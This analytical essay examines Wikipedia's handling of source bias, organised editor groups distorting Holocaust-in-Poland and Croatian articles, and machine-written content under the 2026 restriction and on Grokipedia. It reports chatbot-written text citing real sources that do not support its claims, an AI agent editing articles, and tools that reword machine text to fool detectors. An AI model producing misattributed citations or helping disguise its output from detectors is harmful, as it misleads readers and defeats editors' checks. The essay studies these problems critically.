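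In 2026 Sanger drafted a proposal for a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would have sought changes to the rules on representing viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the draft didn't break the rules, but Sanger's attempt to recruit his followers to help did. Editors banned him indefinitely on 22 June. As Bandler reported in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (2026), they cited "off-wiki canvassing", meaning that he had sought support outside the site. Sanger denies this and called the proceedings a "kangaroo court".

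The rule against canvassing usefully prevents people with large audiences from filling a discussion with supporters who have never read the sources. But it burdens an outnumbered camp more, because that camp can hardly grow without recruiting, while one that already dominates the noticeboards has no need to. If Steinsson is right about who left, the rule now helps preserve the current balance of editors, even when administrators apply it fairly.

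American lawmakers, including the House Oversight Committee, have also opened investigations into alleged bias and manipulation on Wikipedia, according to Talk 1200's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). These inquiries could uncover useful evidence, but they could also pressure volunteers to change a source's rating for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### What unequal ratings can show

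The critics' most striking figures come from a report, quoted by AllSides, that compared Wikipedia's perennial sources list with AllSides' ratings of news outlets' political leaning. Wikipedia's editors had rated none of the 29 right-leaning outlets "generally reliable". They had rated 22 generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, and put five in the "no consensus" category. They had rated 84% of the left-leaning outlets generally reliable.

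Defenders of the list reply that outlets publishing more falsehoods will get worse ratings whatever their politics. Editors have also rated left-wing sites badly, including Occupy Democrats and Daily Kos.

The unequal figures fit both accounts. Suppose editors exclude any outlet whose error rate e is above some limit t. For a political group g, the share they exclude is

$$\text{excluded share}_g = P(e_g > t_g)$$

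Editors may exclude a larger share of right-leaning outlets because those outlets make more errors or because editors hold them to a stricter limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that editors exclude 16% of left-leaning outlets and 76% of right-leaning ones. They could have applied the same 3% limit on error rates to every outlet, and those shares of outlets exceeded it. Or the two groups could have been equally accurate, and editors applied a 5% limit to the left and a 1% limit to the right. Counting exclusions can't distinguish these cases.

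A better test would compare outlets near the cutoff for acceptance. If editors reject a right-leaning outlet with an error rate of 2% and accept a left-leaning one with 4%, they are using different standards. But the ratings are consistent with a single standard if every right-leaning outlet they reject has a higher error rate than every left-leaning outlet they accept, even if they reject many more outlets on the right.

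Existing fact-checks are not good enough to compare outlets' accuracy. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so a famous outlet can collect more failed checks than an obscure one that is equally careless. Media Bias/Fact Check reviews a larger range of outlets but may look at as few as ten headlines and five stories from each. If 4% of an outlet's stories contain a serious error, a sample of five will include at least one of them about 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for an outlet with a 2% error rate. Reliably telling those two outlets apart would take roughly 1,100 stories from each.

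Researchers could instead draw stories at random, remove the outlet's name and have people with different political views check the facts. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, which is easy for dates, figures and quotations but much harder for labels such as "extremist", which cause many of the worst disputes. Researchers could also give Wikipedia's editors files on several outlets, listing the same errors under a left-leaning name in some and a right-leaning name in others. If the name changed the rating, editors would be judging politics as well as accuracy.

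Even fair ratings of outlets could leave articles with a slant. An outlet can get every fact right and still choose its stories to suit one party. Editors try not to lower an outlet's rating for that, and rely on other sources to balance it. If one side of politics has few accurate outlets, editors who follow every rule will still have fewer stories from that side to cite.

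## The Holocaust in Poland and Croatian Wikipedia: organised editors and misused sources

Even fair ratings of sources do not help when an editor cites a good book for something it does not contain. If nobody opens the book, a determined group can keep the citation in place for years. The group can also use talk pages and noticeboards to defend bad sources. A group captures a shared decision process when it gains control of the process and uses it to advance its own view. In 2023, two historians accused a group of editors on English Wikipedia of something close to this. On Croatian Wikipedia, a group of administrators had already kept control for almost a decade.

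### Grabowski and Klein's study

Nazi Germany murdered most of Poland's more than three million Jews. Some Poles risked their lives to hide Jews, while others betrayed or killed them. In July 1941, for example, Polish residents of Jedwabne burned Jewish neighbours alive in a barn. Jan Gross's book *Neighbors*, published in Polish in 2000, made that massacre widely known and led to new research and a nationalist backlash.

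Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, argue that a group of editors brought a nationalist version of the Holocaust's history in Poland into English Wikipedia. They say the group exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, played down Polish antisemitism and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 related pages, including talk pages, noticeboards and arbitration cases, and interviewed editors. They name eleven editors, some no longer active, who together wrote 67% of the article "History of the Jews in Poland".

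The historians chose the articles themselves, so the study cannot show how common such errors are across Wikipedia. Its strength is that it traces individual sentences from the article to the source and through the disputes that followed.

### Real citations that mislead

In March 2011 an editor added to the article on Stawiski, a town in north-eastern Poland, that a Jewish militia had rounded up Polish families for deportation to Siberia after the Soviet invasion of 1939. The footnotes cited works by three scholars. Grabowski and Klein found no mention of Jewish militiamen in Stawiski in any of the three works. One cited passage concerns a Lithuanian town about 240 miles away and does not describe its militiamen as Jewish.

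Two people tried to correct the text, in 2013 and 2015, and its author undid their changes. In March 2018 the editor Icewhiz replaced it, and in June the editor GizzyCatBella put it back. Icewhiz complained to the noticeboard where administrators enforce the Arbitration Committee's rulings. An administrator who admitted knowing little about the subject looked at one of the cited works, found nothing to support the claim, and banned GizzyCatBella from the topic the next day. The false claim, which had a scholarly footnote, had lasted for most of seven years but was gone a day after an administrator took up the complaint.

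A misquotation can be harder to spot. The historian Łukasz Krzyżanowski had written that Jewish survivors regained "the possession, and not ownership" of a relatively large number of properties. He then described how hard it was for them to recover their estates and how quickly most sold what they recovered to Poles. In May 2019 an editor wrote that Krzyżanowski had concluded that "a relatively large number of properties" were returned. A reader who searched the essay for that phrase would have found it and might not have noticed the missing qualification.

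Editors reverted each other over this sentence for about three weeks. An administrator removed Krzyżanowski's name, because misreporting a living scholar could break the policy on living people, but left the claim in place with the comment "Sorry, I don't see the problem." The policy protected the historian's reputation, but readers could still see the same false claim.

An accurate citation can also mislead by giving a marginal view too much weight. In 2012 an editor put a banner on the biography of Antony Polonsky, a historian at Brandeis University, disputing its neutrality because it contained no criticism. The editor who had written the biography then added criticism from a letter by Peter Stachura, whose books blame Poland's Jews for much of the hostility towards them. The journal *History* had rejected the letter, which had appeared only on the website of *Glaukopis*, a Polish nationalist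 journal whose board included Stachura.

The article correctly reported that Stachura had criticised Polonsky. But under the neutrality policy, a letter that no journal had published deserved no space. The criticism stayed in the article for seven years. The page had more than 12,000 views between July 2015, when the available counts begin, and the letter's removal in May 2019.

The last example is "Mark Paul", a pseudonym that may belong to more than one person. It appears on long online documents about Polish-Jewish relations, one of which has 1,609 footnotes. Grabowski and Klein describe these texts as full of antisemitic stereotypes. After a request for comment, editors decided in July 2018 not to cite them. Seven months later an editor added a paragraph to "History of the Jews in Poland" that closely paraphrased one of Mark Paul's essays without naming it. It claimed that Jewish survivors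 had reclaimed their property quickly and cheaply.

Other editors restored the paragraph after its removal. An administrator indefinitely blocked one person who had deleted it as "antisemitic vandalism", judging the phrase a personal attack. Administrators dismissed a complaint about the plagiarism as a dispute over content. Excluding a source makes it easy to find footnotes that name it, but does little to stop an editor from copying its text without naming it.

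### The accused editors' reply

Two of the editors named in the study published replies. Piotr Konieczny, a scholar at Hanyang University in South Korea who edits as Piotrus, responded in the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* six days after the study appeared. According to Kolbe, Cuerden and Bri (2023), in *Arbitrators open case after article alleges Wikipedia "intentionally distorts" Holocaust coverage*, he objected that the edit histories did not support many of the study's factual claims and that the study quoted selectively. The other editor, known as Volunteer Marek, published a response in several parts.

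Some of the study's footnotes support Konieczny on details. For example, Grabowski and Klein say one editor wrote the notorious false claim that the Germans killed 200,000 non-Jewish Poles at a camp in Warsaw. Their footnote shows that this editor wrote of 200,000 "people", and that someone outside the named group added the next year that most were non-Jewish Poles. An unregistered editor, not one of the eleven, first wrote the sentence claiming that the Germans executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews.

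The intent claimed in the study's title is also harder to prove than the errors. Grabowski and Klein concede that Piotrus probably did not know most of what they report about Stachura, though he knew what the letter said. There is direct evidence that some of the editors coordinated in the past. In 2009 leaked e-mails showed members of a private mailing list, including Piotrus and Volunteer Marek, helping each other in disputes, and the Arbitration Committee penalised them. In 2021 Piotrus tried to recruit voters from the Polish edition for an English dispute. But for most of the later disputes, Grabowski and Klein infer coordination from how quickly the same people appeared on the same pages. People who share an interest and watch the same articles would do that without planning it.

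These objections do not affect the study's comparison of articles with their sources. The works cited for the claim about a Jewish militia in Stawiski do not mention one there, regardless of who added the claim or why. Nathan TeBlunthuis reviewed the study for The Signpost and accepted its main finding that English Wikipedia had systematically misled readers about the Holocaust in Poland, although Konieczny shared the byline of that issue's research column.

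Editors on the other side were also at fault. The Arbitration Committee banned Icewhiz, who had corrected many of the errors, from the whole site for harassing other editors outside Wikipedia. At least two accounts that later joined these disputes also turned out to belong to Icewhiz. An editor can be right about a source and still break the rules of the discussion, which mattered a great deal once the Committee took up the case.

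### Why the Committee judged conduct

The Arbitration Committee opened proceedings on 13 February 2023, four days after the study appeared. The Committee usually waits for editors to bring a case, but it had already ruled on this subject in 2009 and 2019. It announced its decision on 20 May. Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the arbitrators said they had considered only editors' conduct. They did not decide which account of history was right or whether the study was accurate.

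The Committee does not settle historical questions. A panel with that power would be an editorial board, which the site has always avoided. It would also give organised groups more reason to seek seats, because winning a few would let them decide the content of articles.

Misusing a source is both bad conduct and a question of content, and nobody can detect it without reading the source. Administrators often declined to read sources. One, dealing with a complaint on another subject, wrote, "I can not, and will not, read each and every source to verify." In the Committee's 2019 case, Icewhiz had to fit the evidence of falsified citations into a strict word limit, so it became a string of abbreviations and links. One arbitrator later admitted that the case had been "on the back burner" because of a bigger scandal. The Committee banned both Icewhiz and Volunteer Marek from the topic for their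 behaviour, and lifted Volunteer Marek's ban fourteen months later.

In 2023 the Committee again barred Volunteer Marek, along with a second editor who faced similar accusations, as The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute* reported. It also barred a third editor, who had tried to correct the distortions, for uncivil conduct. All three could appeal after a year. A majority of arbitrators voted against banning Volunteer Marek from the whole site. During the case, the Committee blocked GizzyCatBella as a second account of an editor whom administrators had blocked in 2011.

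### The sourcing restriction

The decision also set a special rule for articles on Polish history during the Second World War and on the history of Jews in Poland. It favours peer-reviewed journal articles, academic books from reputable publishers, and articles published by reputable institutions. If someone removes any other kind of source, nobody may restore it without first getting consensus on the article's talk page or the Reliable Sources Noticeboard. Administrators can enforce this by locking pages, banning editors from the topic or blocking them.

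This restriction replaced a similar one from 2019 that had proved hard to enforce. In January 2021 Volunteer Marek restored several non-scholarly sources to "The Holocaust in Poland", including work by Mark Paul. Another editor, Buidhe, reported this. Administrators voted five to one to take no action, and they warned Buidhe for not discussing the matter enough before complaining.

The new rule should be easier to apply, because an administrator only needs to check the page history to see whether someone restored a removed source, and the talk page or noticeboard to see whether a discussion had approved it. Deciding whether a source belongs to one of the three favoured kinds takes some judgement but little knowledge of wartime Poland.

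Under the rule, any editor could have removed Stachura's letter and kept it out unless a discussion supported it. The rule would not have stopped the claims about Stawiski or Krzyżanowski, because the editors who made them cited scholarly work. It can also keep out good sources. For several months in 2021, Volunteer Marek and GizzyCatBella deleted reports by *Gazeta Wyborcza*, one of Poland's most respected newspapers, from the biography of *Glaukopis*'s editor-in-chief, who had posted a drawing of Barack Obama with a noose around his neck. Newspapers are not on the list of favoured sources, so where the rule applies, one deletion can force other editors to win a discussion before they restore an accurate report.

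### Klein's objection

In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, issued in response to the proposed decision, Klein argued that the Committee had avoided the real problem. She summed up its message as "there's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." She argued that the arbitrators were not historians and could not tell when an editor was lying, and said the Committee should have asked historians for help, as some editors had suggested.

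She also said the arbitrators had done nothing about fringe sources. That is too harsh, because the sourcing rule in their final decision is aimed at such sources. Her complaint about misrepresented sources is stronger, because none of the reported measures requires anyone to compare a disputed sentence with its citation.

Historians would have helped most where editors disagreed about how much weight a scholar deserved. Wikipedia's biography of Richard Lukas, who wrote a book on Polish victims of the Germans, reported several positive reviews and "a single dissenting critical review". David Engel, a leading historian of the Holocaust, wrote the critical review, which was thirteen pages long. Most of the favourable ones ran to a page or two, and their writers had much less expertise. An outsider who counts reviews will misjudge how much weight Lukas deserves. In the Stawiski case, though,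 anyone willing to read the cited work could have found the problem.

Wikipedia would also have had to decide which historians to ask. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body, has more than 400 employees with doctorates, and according to Grabowski and Klein it now aims to clear the country's reputation. A panel chosen by credentials alone could include its staff. Grabowski is an expert on the subject but also a party to the dispute, because a state-subsidised group backed a lawsuit he faced as a historian. A fair panel would need open rules for choosing its members and published reasons for its findings, so that editors could dispute them.

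### Croatian Wikipedia

The editors in the Polish dispute had no control over the administrators who heard complaints about them. On Croatian Wikipedia, the people accused of distorting articles were themselves administrators.

In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of Croatian Wikipedia that it had commissioned. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the assessment found that a group had effectively controlled the site from 2011 to 2020 and had systematically produced articles that rewrote history to match the views of the radical right. The group's members appeared to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

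The group kept control by blocking its critics' accounts. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article about the edition on the mirror site Knowledge (XXG), administrators reportedly harassed people who tried to remove biased passages and soon blocked them permanently on various pretexts. Blocked critics could no longer take part in the discussions that might have changed a page or removed an administrator, so the remaining editors could say that nobody objected.

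The group's sourcing was just as closed. Articles often relied on a far-right web portal as a "reliable" source, and one of the people the Croatian press named in the affair was an editor of that portal. A Croatian article could therefore follow the letter of the verifiability rule, with a published page cited in support of each claim, while the same small group supplied both the article and its sources. Requiring reliable sources protects readers only if someone outside the group can question those sources.

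The press exposed the problem in 2013, and Croatia's education minister at the time said that a minority had "usurped the right to edit" the site. But the group kept control for about seven more years. Its critics opened requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, the outside venue available to them, where volunteers from all the Foundation's projects discuss shared business. According to the assessment, as quoted by The Signpost, this system evidently failed to solve the problem, and there was no adequate alternative. The assessment describes this as a significant weakness in the governance of the whole movement.

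Accounts differ on who broke the group's hold. The Record credits the Foundation with banning an administrator after its investigation. Editors' accounts credit volunteers, who banned the administrator from all the projects after a public discussion in late 2020. The group had already lost control when the assessment came out, so its publication could not have been the cause. The ban succeeded after years of complaints about articles had failed, because it took away a person's power to block critics.

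The assessment partly blamed the unusual split into separate editions for closely related languages. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can largely understand one another, but each language has its own Wikipedia, and there is a fourth in Serbo-Croatian. A critic who gave up on the Croatian edition could write for one of the others, which was easier than fighting a block but left one fewer critic there to oppose its editors.

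Critics on English Wikipedia could appeal to uninvolved editors in their own community. The group lost when enough of them took part, as in the request for comment on Mark Paul and the dispute over a book of essays whose editor ran the press that published it. It won when few did, as in a 2021 noticeboard discussion of *Glaukopis*. Critics on the Croatian edition had to persuade people from other editions, many of whom could not read the articles and had reason to respect each edition's right to govern itself.

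### What makes a dispute process easy to capture

Small groups have the most power where few people take part. In August 2021 an editor tried to add three sentences about a new Polish law on property restitution to "The Holocaust in Poland". Eighteen people responded to the request for comment, and eleven opposed the addition. Grabowski and Klein count six of those eleven among the group, so without them the vote would have been five against and at most seven in favour. Their votes decided the outcome, though each of the six may have had good reasons, since an article on the Holocaust need not cover a law from 2021.

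A group does not even need a majority to block a change. By Steinsson's estimate, consensus usually takes about two-thirds of the participants. If *k* editors oppose a change and *n* support it, it succeeds only when

$$\frac{n}{n+k} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \ge 2k$$

Six determined editors can therefore block a change unless at least twelve others support it. A change might get that much support on a busy noticeboard, but it almost never does on the talk page of a small town's article. Croatian Wikipedia has few editors overall, with 13 administrators and about 490 accounts active in a month at a recent count, a tiny fraction of the English edition's numbers.

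Stamina adds to this advantage because a dispute can start again whenever somebody restores a sentence. Suppose twelve editors oppose a group of six, and each of the twelve has an 80% chance of returning for another round. After four rounds about five of them will be left, and the group will outnumber them even if nobody has changed their mind. In practice, the difference in effort was often large. Piotrus made 27,423 edits in his busiest year, while 96% of editors make fewer than 1,200. In March 2021 he and Volunteer Marek made 39 changes to the article on the Institute of National Remembrance in four and a half hours, leaving others little time to examine them.

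Several editors told Grabowski and Klein, or wrote on Wikipedia, that they had given up on the subject because of such fights. Fringe editors also left after losing disputes elsewhere on the site, so exhaustion can drive out people on either side of an argument.

A group can win disputes without good evidence when nobody checks its citations. Readers click a reference in only about one in 300 page views, and an English-speaking administrator may be unable to read a Polish book even with a copy at hand. Adding a footnote takes a minute and disproving it perhaps an afternoon, so an editor willing to misuse sources can create work faster than honest editors can do it. Requiring whoever adds a disputed claim to quote the supporting passage, with a translation where necessary, would shift much of that work to them. The quotation would have to include the whole sentence, because the misleading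 quotation from Krzyżanowski's essay left out only the words about possession and ownership.

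## Machine-written articles: Wikipedia's 2026 restriction and Grokipedia

The editors who misused sources on Polish history still had to write their own sentences and find footnotes, which limited how much they could add. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to get both from a chatbot in seconds. A well-meaning student can now make as much work for Wikipedia's volunteers as a determined propagandist. In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors prohibited almost all text written by language models. Elon Musk's company xAI had already launched Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia that has footnotes like Wikipedia's but no volunteer editors.

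### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into what they add, so that others don't have to clean up after them. Honest writing took time, which helped editors keep to this contract. To add a sourced sentence, Ana had to find a source, read it and put its content into her own words. To check her sentence, Ben had to find and read the source. Writing the sentence took roughly as long as checking it, and Ana had already found and read the source herself.

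Suppose volunteers spend $H_w$ hours writing and $H_c$ hours checking, and that one sentence takes $w$ hours to write and $c$ hours to check. The share of new sentences they can check is then

$$\frac{H_c / c}{H_w / w} = \frac{H_c}{H_w} \times \frac{w}{c}$$

If Wikipedia editors spend one hour checking for every four hours writing, and both jobs take 15 minutes a sentence, they can check a quarter of the sentences they add. If a chatbot cuts writing time to one minute a sentence and nothing else changes, they can check one in 60. The unchecked sentences are also likely to be worse, because the person who pasted them in may never have opened the source.

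Editors used to save time by trusting some contributors more than others. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports on a panel held by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write Wikipedia articles. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that editors had judged strangers by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and that plausible machine-written text "really breaks down those signals". People promoting a person or product once had to work at imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone, but a chatbot now does it for them. These promoters target even obscure articles because chatbots quickly pick up new edits to Wikipedia.

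Machine-written articles had begun to appear on Wikipedia by 2024. Brooks et al. (2024) ran recent articles through two programs that detect machine-written text, set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The programs flagged more than 5% of new English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional or took one side of a controversy.

### What Wiki Education found in its students' articles

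Wiki Education brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). In 2025 Ross ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. All of the flagged articles were created after ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles alongside their sources.

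They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

These citations are harder to catch than invented ones because a reader has to check what the book says, not just whether it exists. If Ana's chatbot cites five genuine local histories for five sentences about the bridge, Ben may have to read all five to find that none of them mentions it. Ross said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". This is probably because the model writes the sentence from its training and then attaches a source that looks suitable.

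The staff read only the flagged articles, so they could not compare them with articles that students wrote themselves. Some of those students will have misread their sources too, and their share is needed to work out how much of the failure rate is due to chatbots. Pangram may also have missed some machine-written articles, and Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), says the organisation has no good way to count them.

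It is clearer how much work the cleanup took. Wiki Education estimates that its staff spent far more time on the articles than their authors had. The staff moved some back to draft pages, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors objected to several of those deletions, even though the staff had judged the text entirely made up.

In the second half of 2025 the organisation began to scan participants' edits almost as they made them, and to e-mail anyone whose text Pangram flagged. About 5% of participants had flagged text in live articles, while staff had expected 25% from the earlier trend. The share of text added by students that Pangram flagged, including drafts, peaked in spring 2025 and was just over 10% by the first half of 2026. Some students may have stopped using chatbots, and others may have learned to disguise the results with programs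 that reword machine-written text to fool detectors.

Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask its author to quote, for each claim, the paragraph of the source that supports it. If the author can do this, the text may go back. This makes the person who saved time on the writing do the checking, and nobody has to prove who or what wrote the text. Many instructors tried and failed to verify work that their students swore they had written themselves. Wunsch, who teaches art history with Wikipedia assignments, told the panel that he had always found something in flagged text that failed verification.

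Wiki Education warned that its 2025 findings might not last, because the technology changes quickly. Ross still described the same weakness in September 2026.

### Faster deletion and the March 2026 guideline

Wikipedia editors normally spend a week discussing whether to delete an article. In August 2025, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported, they let administrators delete some machine-written articles without that discussion. The argument was that editors must be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them.

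The rule covers articles that evidently nobody reviewed before publishing. Signs include phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user and plainly wrong citations, such as a link to a paper that doesn't exist. The forum user coyotino quotes press coverage that mentions the case of a computing article citing research on beetles.

Administrators can apply the rule quickly because such signs are easy to spot, but it misses most of the problems Wiki Education found. Of the 178 flagged articles, about 12 had invented sources, while about 120 or more cited suitable sources that didn't support the text. Another user in the same forum thread pointed out that a program to remove the signs before publication would not be hard to write.

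On 24 November 2025 Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline, quoted in full by Willison (2025), that language models can be useful but should not be used "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". Editors could still add machine-written paragraphs to existing articles. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

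Over the winter, administrators received more and more complaints about machine-written text. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer whom IBTimes UK later interviewed about the ban for *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), proposed a stronger guideline. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause more disruption than any human editor.

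Editors accepted the proposal on 20 March. Quartz reported the result as 40 to 2. As 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes it, the guideline gives as its reason that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", and prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, describe two exceptions:

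- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English. They must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, they should remove any invented material and check the original article's sources.

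Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar guideline in May, with the same two exceptions, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reported. The guideline also lets editors use models for tasks that produce no article text, such as finding sources.

Ana's five sentences all have footnotes, so under the ordinary rules Ben must name a specific problem before he removes them, and that could mean getting hold of five books. Under the English guideline, it is enough that a machine wrote them, so he can remove the whole paragraph about as quickly as Ana pasted it in.

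But editors can't look up who wrote a paragraph in a book, as they could the date of the bridge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 45 machine-written articles and about 10 that people wrote, so roughly one flag in six will be wrong. Pangram seems to do better, having flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT. Even so, Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof.

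David Lovett, an experienced editor, told Adair that the guideline was not strict enough. Its strictness matters less than whether editors can enforce it. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text containing a major chatbot's hidden markers. The warning will stop some newcomers who don't know the rule, but it won't appear if someone retypes the text, because the markers will be gone.

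### The case for permitting such tools

The guideline prohibits good machine-written text along with bad. If an editor has a model write a paragraph, then checks every sentence against its source and corrects the mistakes, the editor has met the burden of proof under Wikipedia's older rules. Banning that paragraph is justified only if such editors are rare, or if nobody can tell them apart from people who checked nothing.

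Models also help with work other than writing. Wiki Education surveyed seven classes in autumn 2025 and received 102 reports of students using AI, mostly ChatGPT. In 87% of the reports, the student found it helpful, for example in noticing gaps in an article or finding sources. The survey measured students' opinions, not whether their articles improved. Jimmy Wales opposes letting AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*), but he thinks agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

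Korean Wikipedia offers the best evidence for letting language models write article text. One of its editors told researchers that the Korean edition had about 10% as many articles as the English one but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Translating English articles was the obvious way to grow, but it was slow. With support from Wikimedia Korea, a volunteer built WikiVault, which uses a language model to translate an English article and then replaces its links and templates with Korean ones. The editor sees both versions side by side, corrects the Korean and publishes it.

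Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, studied WikiVault's first ten months through edit logs and interviews with ten of its users. Only 55 editors used WikiVault, but they created 7,607 articles with it, or about 138 each. Those articles made up 11.1% of all new articles, and the group's WikiVault edits accounted for 27% of the text that editors added to the site. Nearly 80% of the 55 had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried WikiVault.

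The developers had expected trouble, so they required editors to switch the tool on in their settings, which kept out people who might have produced articles carelessly. The tool also showed a notice telling editors to review every translation, and it tagged each edit so that others could find it.

Even with these precautions, editors produced articles faster than they could be reviewed. One editor often published a translation at once and planned to check it later, and another counted 3,366 unreviewed translations in the queue. Volunteers made a separate list of WikiVault articles that needed review and formed a team to work through it. One volunteer feared that the backlog would lead to a complete ban on AI and proposed a daily limit for each user, which the community introduced on 23 February 2026. The limit addresses the same imbalance as the English guideline, but it slows the writing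 instead of prohibiting it.

Song and colleagues matched 4,360 WikiVault articles with other new articles from the same weeks on similar topics. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at the start and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. They did not measure whether the translations were accurate. The lasting difference in length may mean the text was sound, but Wikipedia's hoaxes also survive for years when nobody checks them. After the first week, other editors were hardly more involved with the WikiVault articles than with the matched ones.

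A translation also repeats the English article's errors. Editors told the researchers that they seldom questioned the article's references, and one said that using WikiVault means assuming they are reasonably sound. The false claim about a Jewish militia in Stawiski could have been translated into Korean with its scholarly footnotes intact, and Korean readers would have been even less likely to check them.

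WikiVault can also draft an article from web searches, as a chatbot does, but editors used this feature for fewer than 1% of the articles they created with WikiVault. One editor who tried it for an article on a Korean stew had to start the sourcing again because the draft relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia would not accept.

The Korean results therefore support the English guideline's exception for translation more than they count against the ban on drafting. They also suggest that the exception lacks a way to track machine-written text. The community could see from WikiVault's tags how much unreviewed text it had and which articles contained it, whereas on other editions, editors' use of language models usually leaves no trace in an article's history.

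404 Media reported that English Wikipedia editors found errors in AI translations by people working with OKA, an organisation that pays translators. OKA had recommended Grok, xAI's model, until an in-house test found ChatGPT and Claude more accurate. Editors decided to block any OKA translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for text that fails verification, rather than ban all of OKA's translations. The rule applies whatever tool the translator used, but someone has to find four errors before a translator is blocked.

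### How Grokipedia makes and corrects articles

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, all under the control of Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis copied nearly all of them within three days and compared each with the Wikipedia article of the same title. They split the articles into short passages and used embeddings, as a search tool would, to score how similar the passages were.

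About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.90 out of 1. The rest had no notice and averaged 0.77, but some of these also contained copied passages. For example, the page on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996" without crediting it. Grok mostly left Wikipedia's weaker articles alone and rewrote its best ones. It also rewrote 93% of the articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial.

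Only the articles with a notice had a public log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text, and those were the articles Grok had changed least.

In November 2025, Grokipedia had no human editors or talk pages, according to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, and a reader who found a mistake could only send a note to the chatbot, Grok. DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford, found that her own entry falsely accused her team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. She traced the claim to a commentator whose story another writer had repeated in written testimony to Congress, which gave it an official-looking source. She reported the error, and Grok fixed it about two weeks later.

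Two weeks is not slow by Wikipedia's standards, since Seigenthaler's false biography stayed up for four months. The correction also reached every later reader, which most chatbots don't offer. But Grok both wrote the entry and decided the complaint, and nobody else could overrule it. If Grok had refused, DiResta could not have asked for a second opinion or learned what evidence would change the answer. On Wikipedia, she could have presented her evidence on the talk page, and any editor who saw that the accusation was badly sourced would have been expected to remove it without waiting for a discussion.

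Organised editors can't exhaust an automated judge, and it could read a Polish source that an English-speaking administrator can't. These advantages would matter more if someone else could review its decisions. Without such review, whoever sets Grok's instructions can change how it treats every article at once, whereas the group that captured Croatian Wikipedia had to block its critics one at a time.

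### The sources Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared both encyclopedias' citations with Wikipedia's perennial sources list and with independent ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
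| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that outside ratings score 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The percentages don't reflect that Grokipedia has almost twice as many citations in total. For every 1,000 citations in Wikipedia's versions of these articles, 127 lead to generally reliable sources and 29 to generally unreliable ones. Grokipedia has nearly 2,000 citations for every 1,000 of Wikipedia's, and about 150 of them lead to generally reliable sources and more than 100 to generally unreliable ones. Grok seems to have added sources indiscriminately. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

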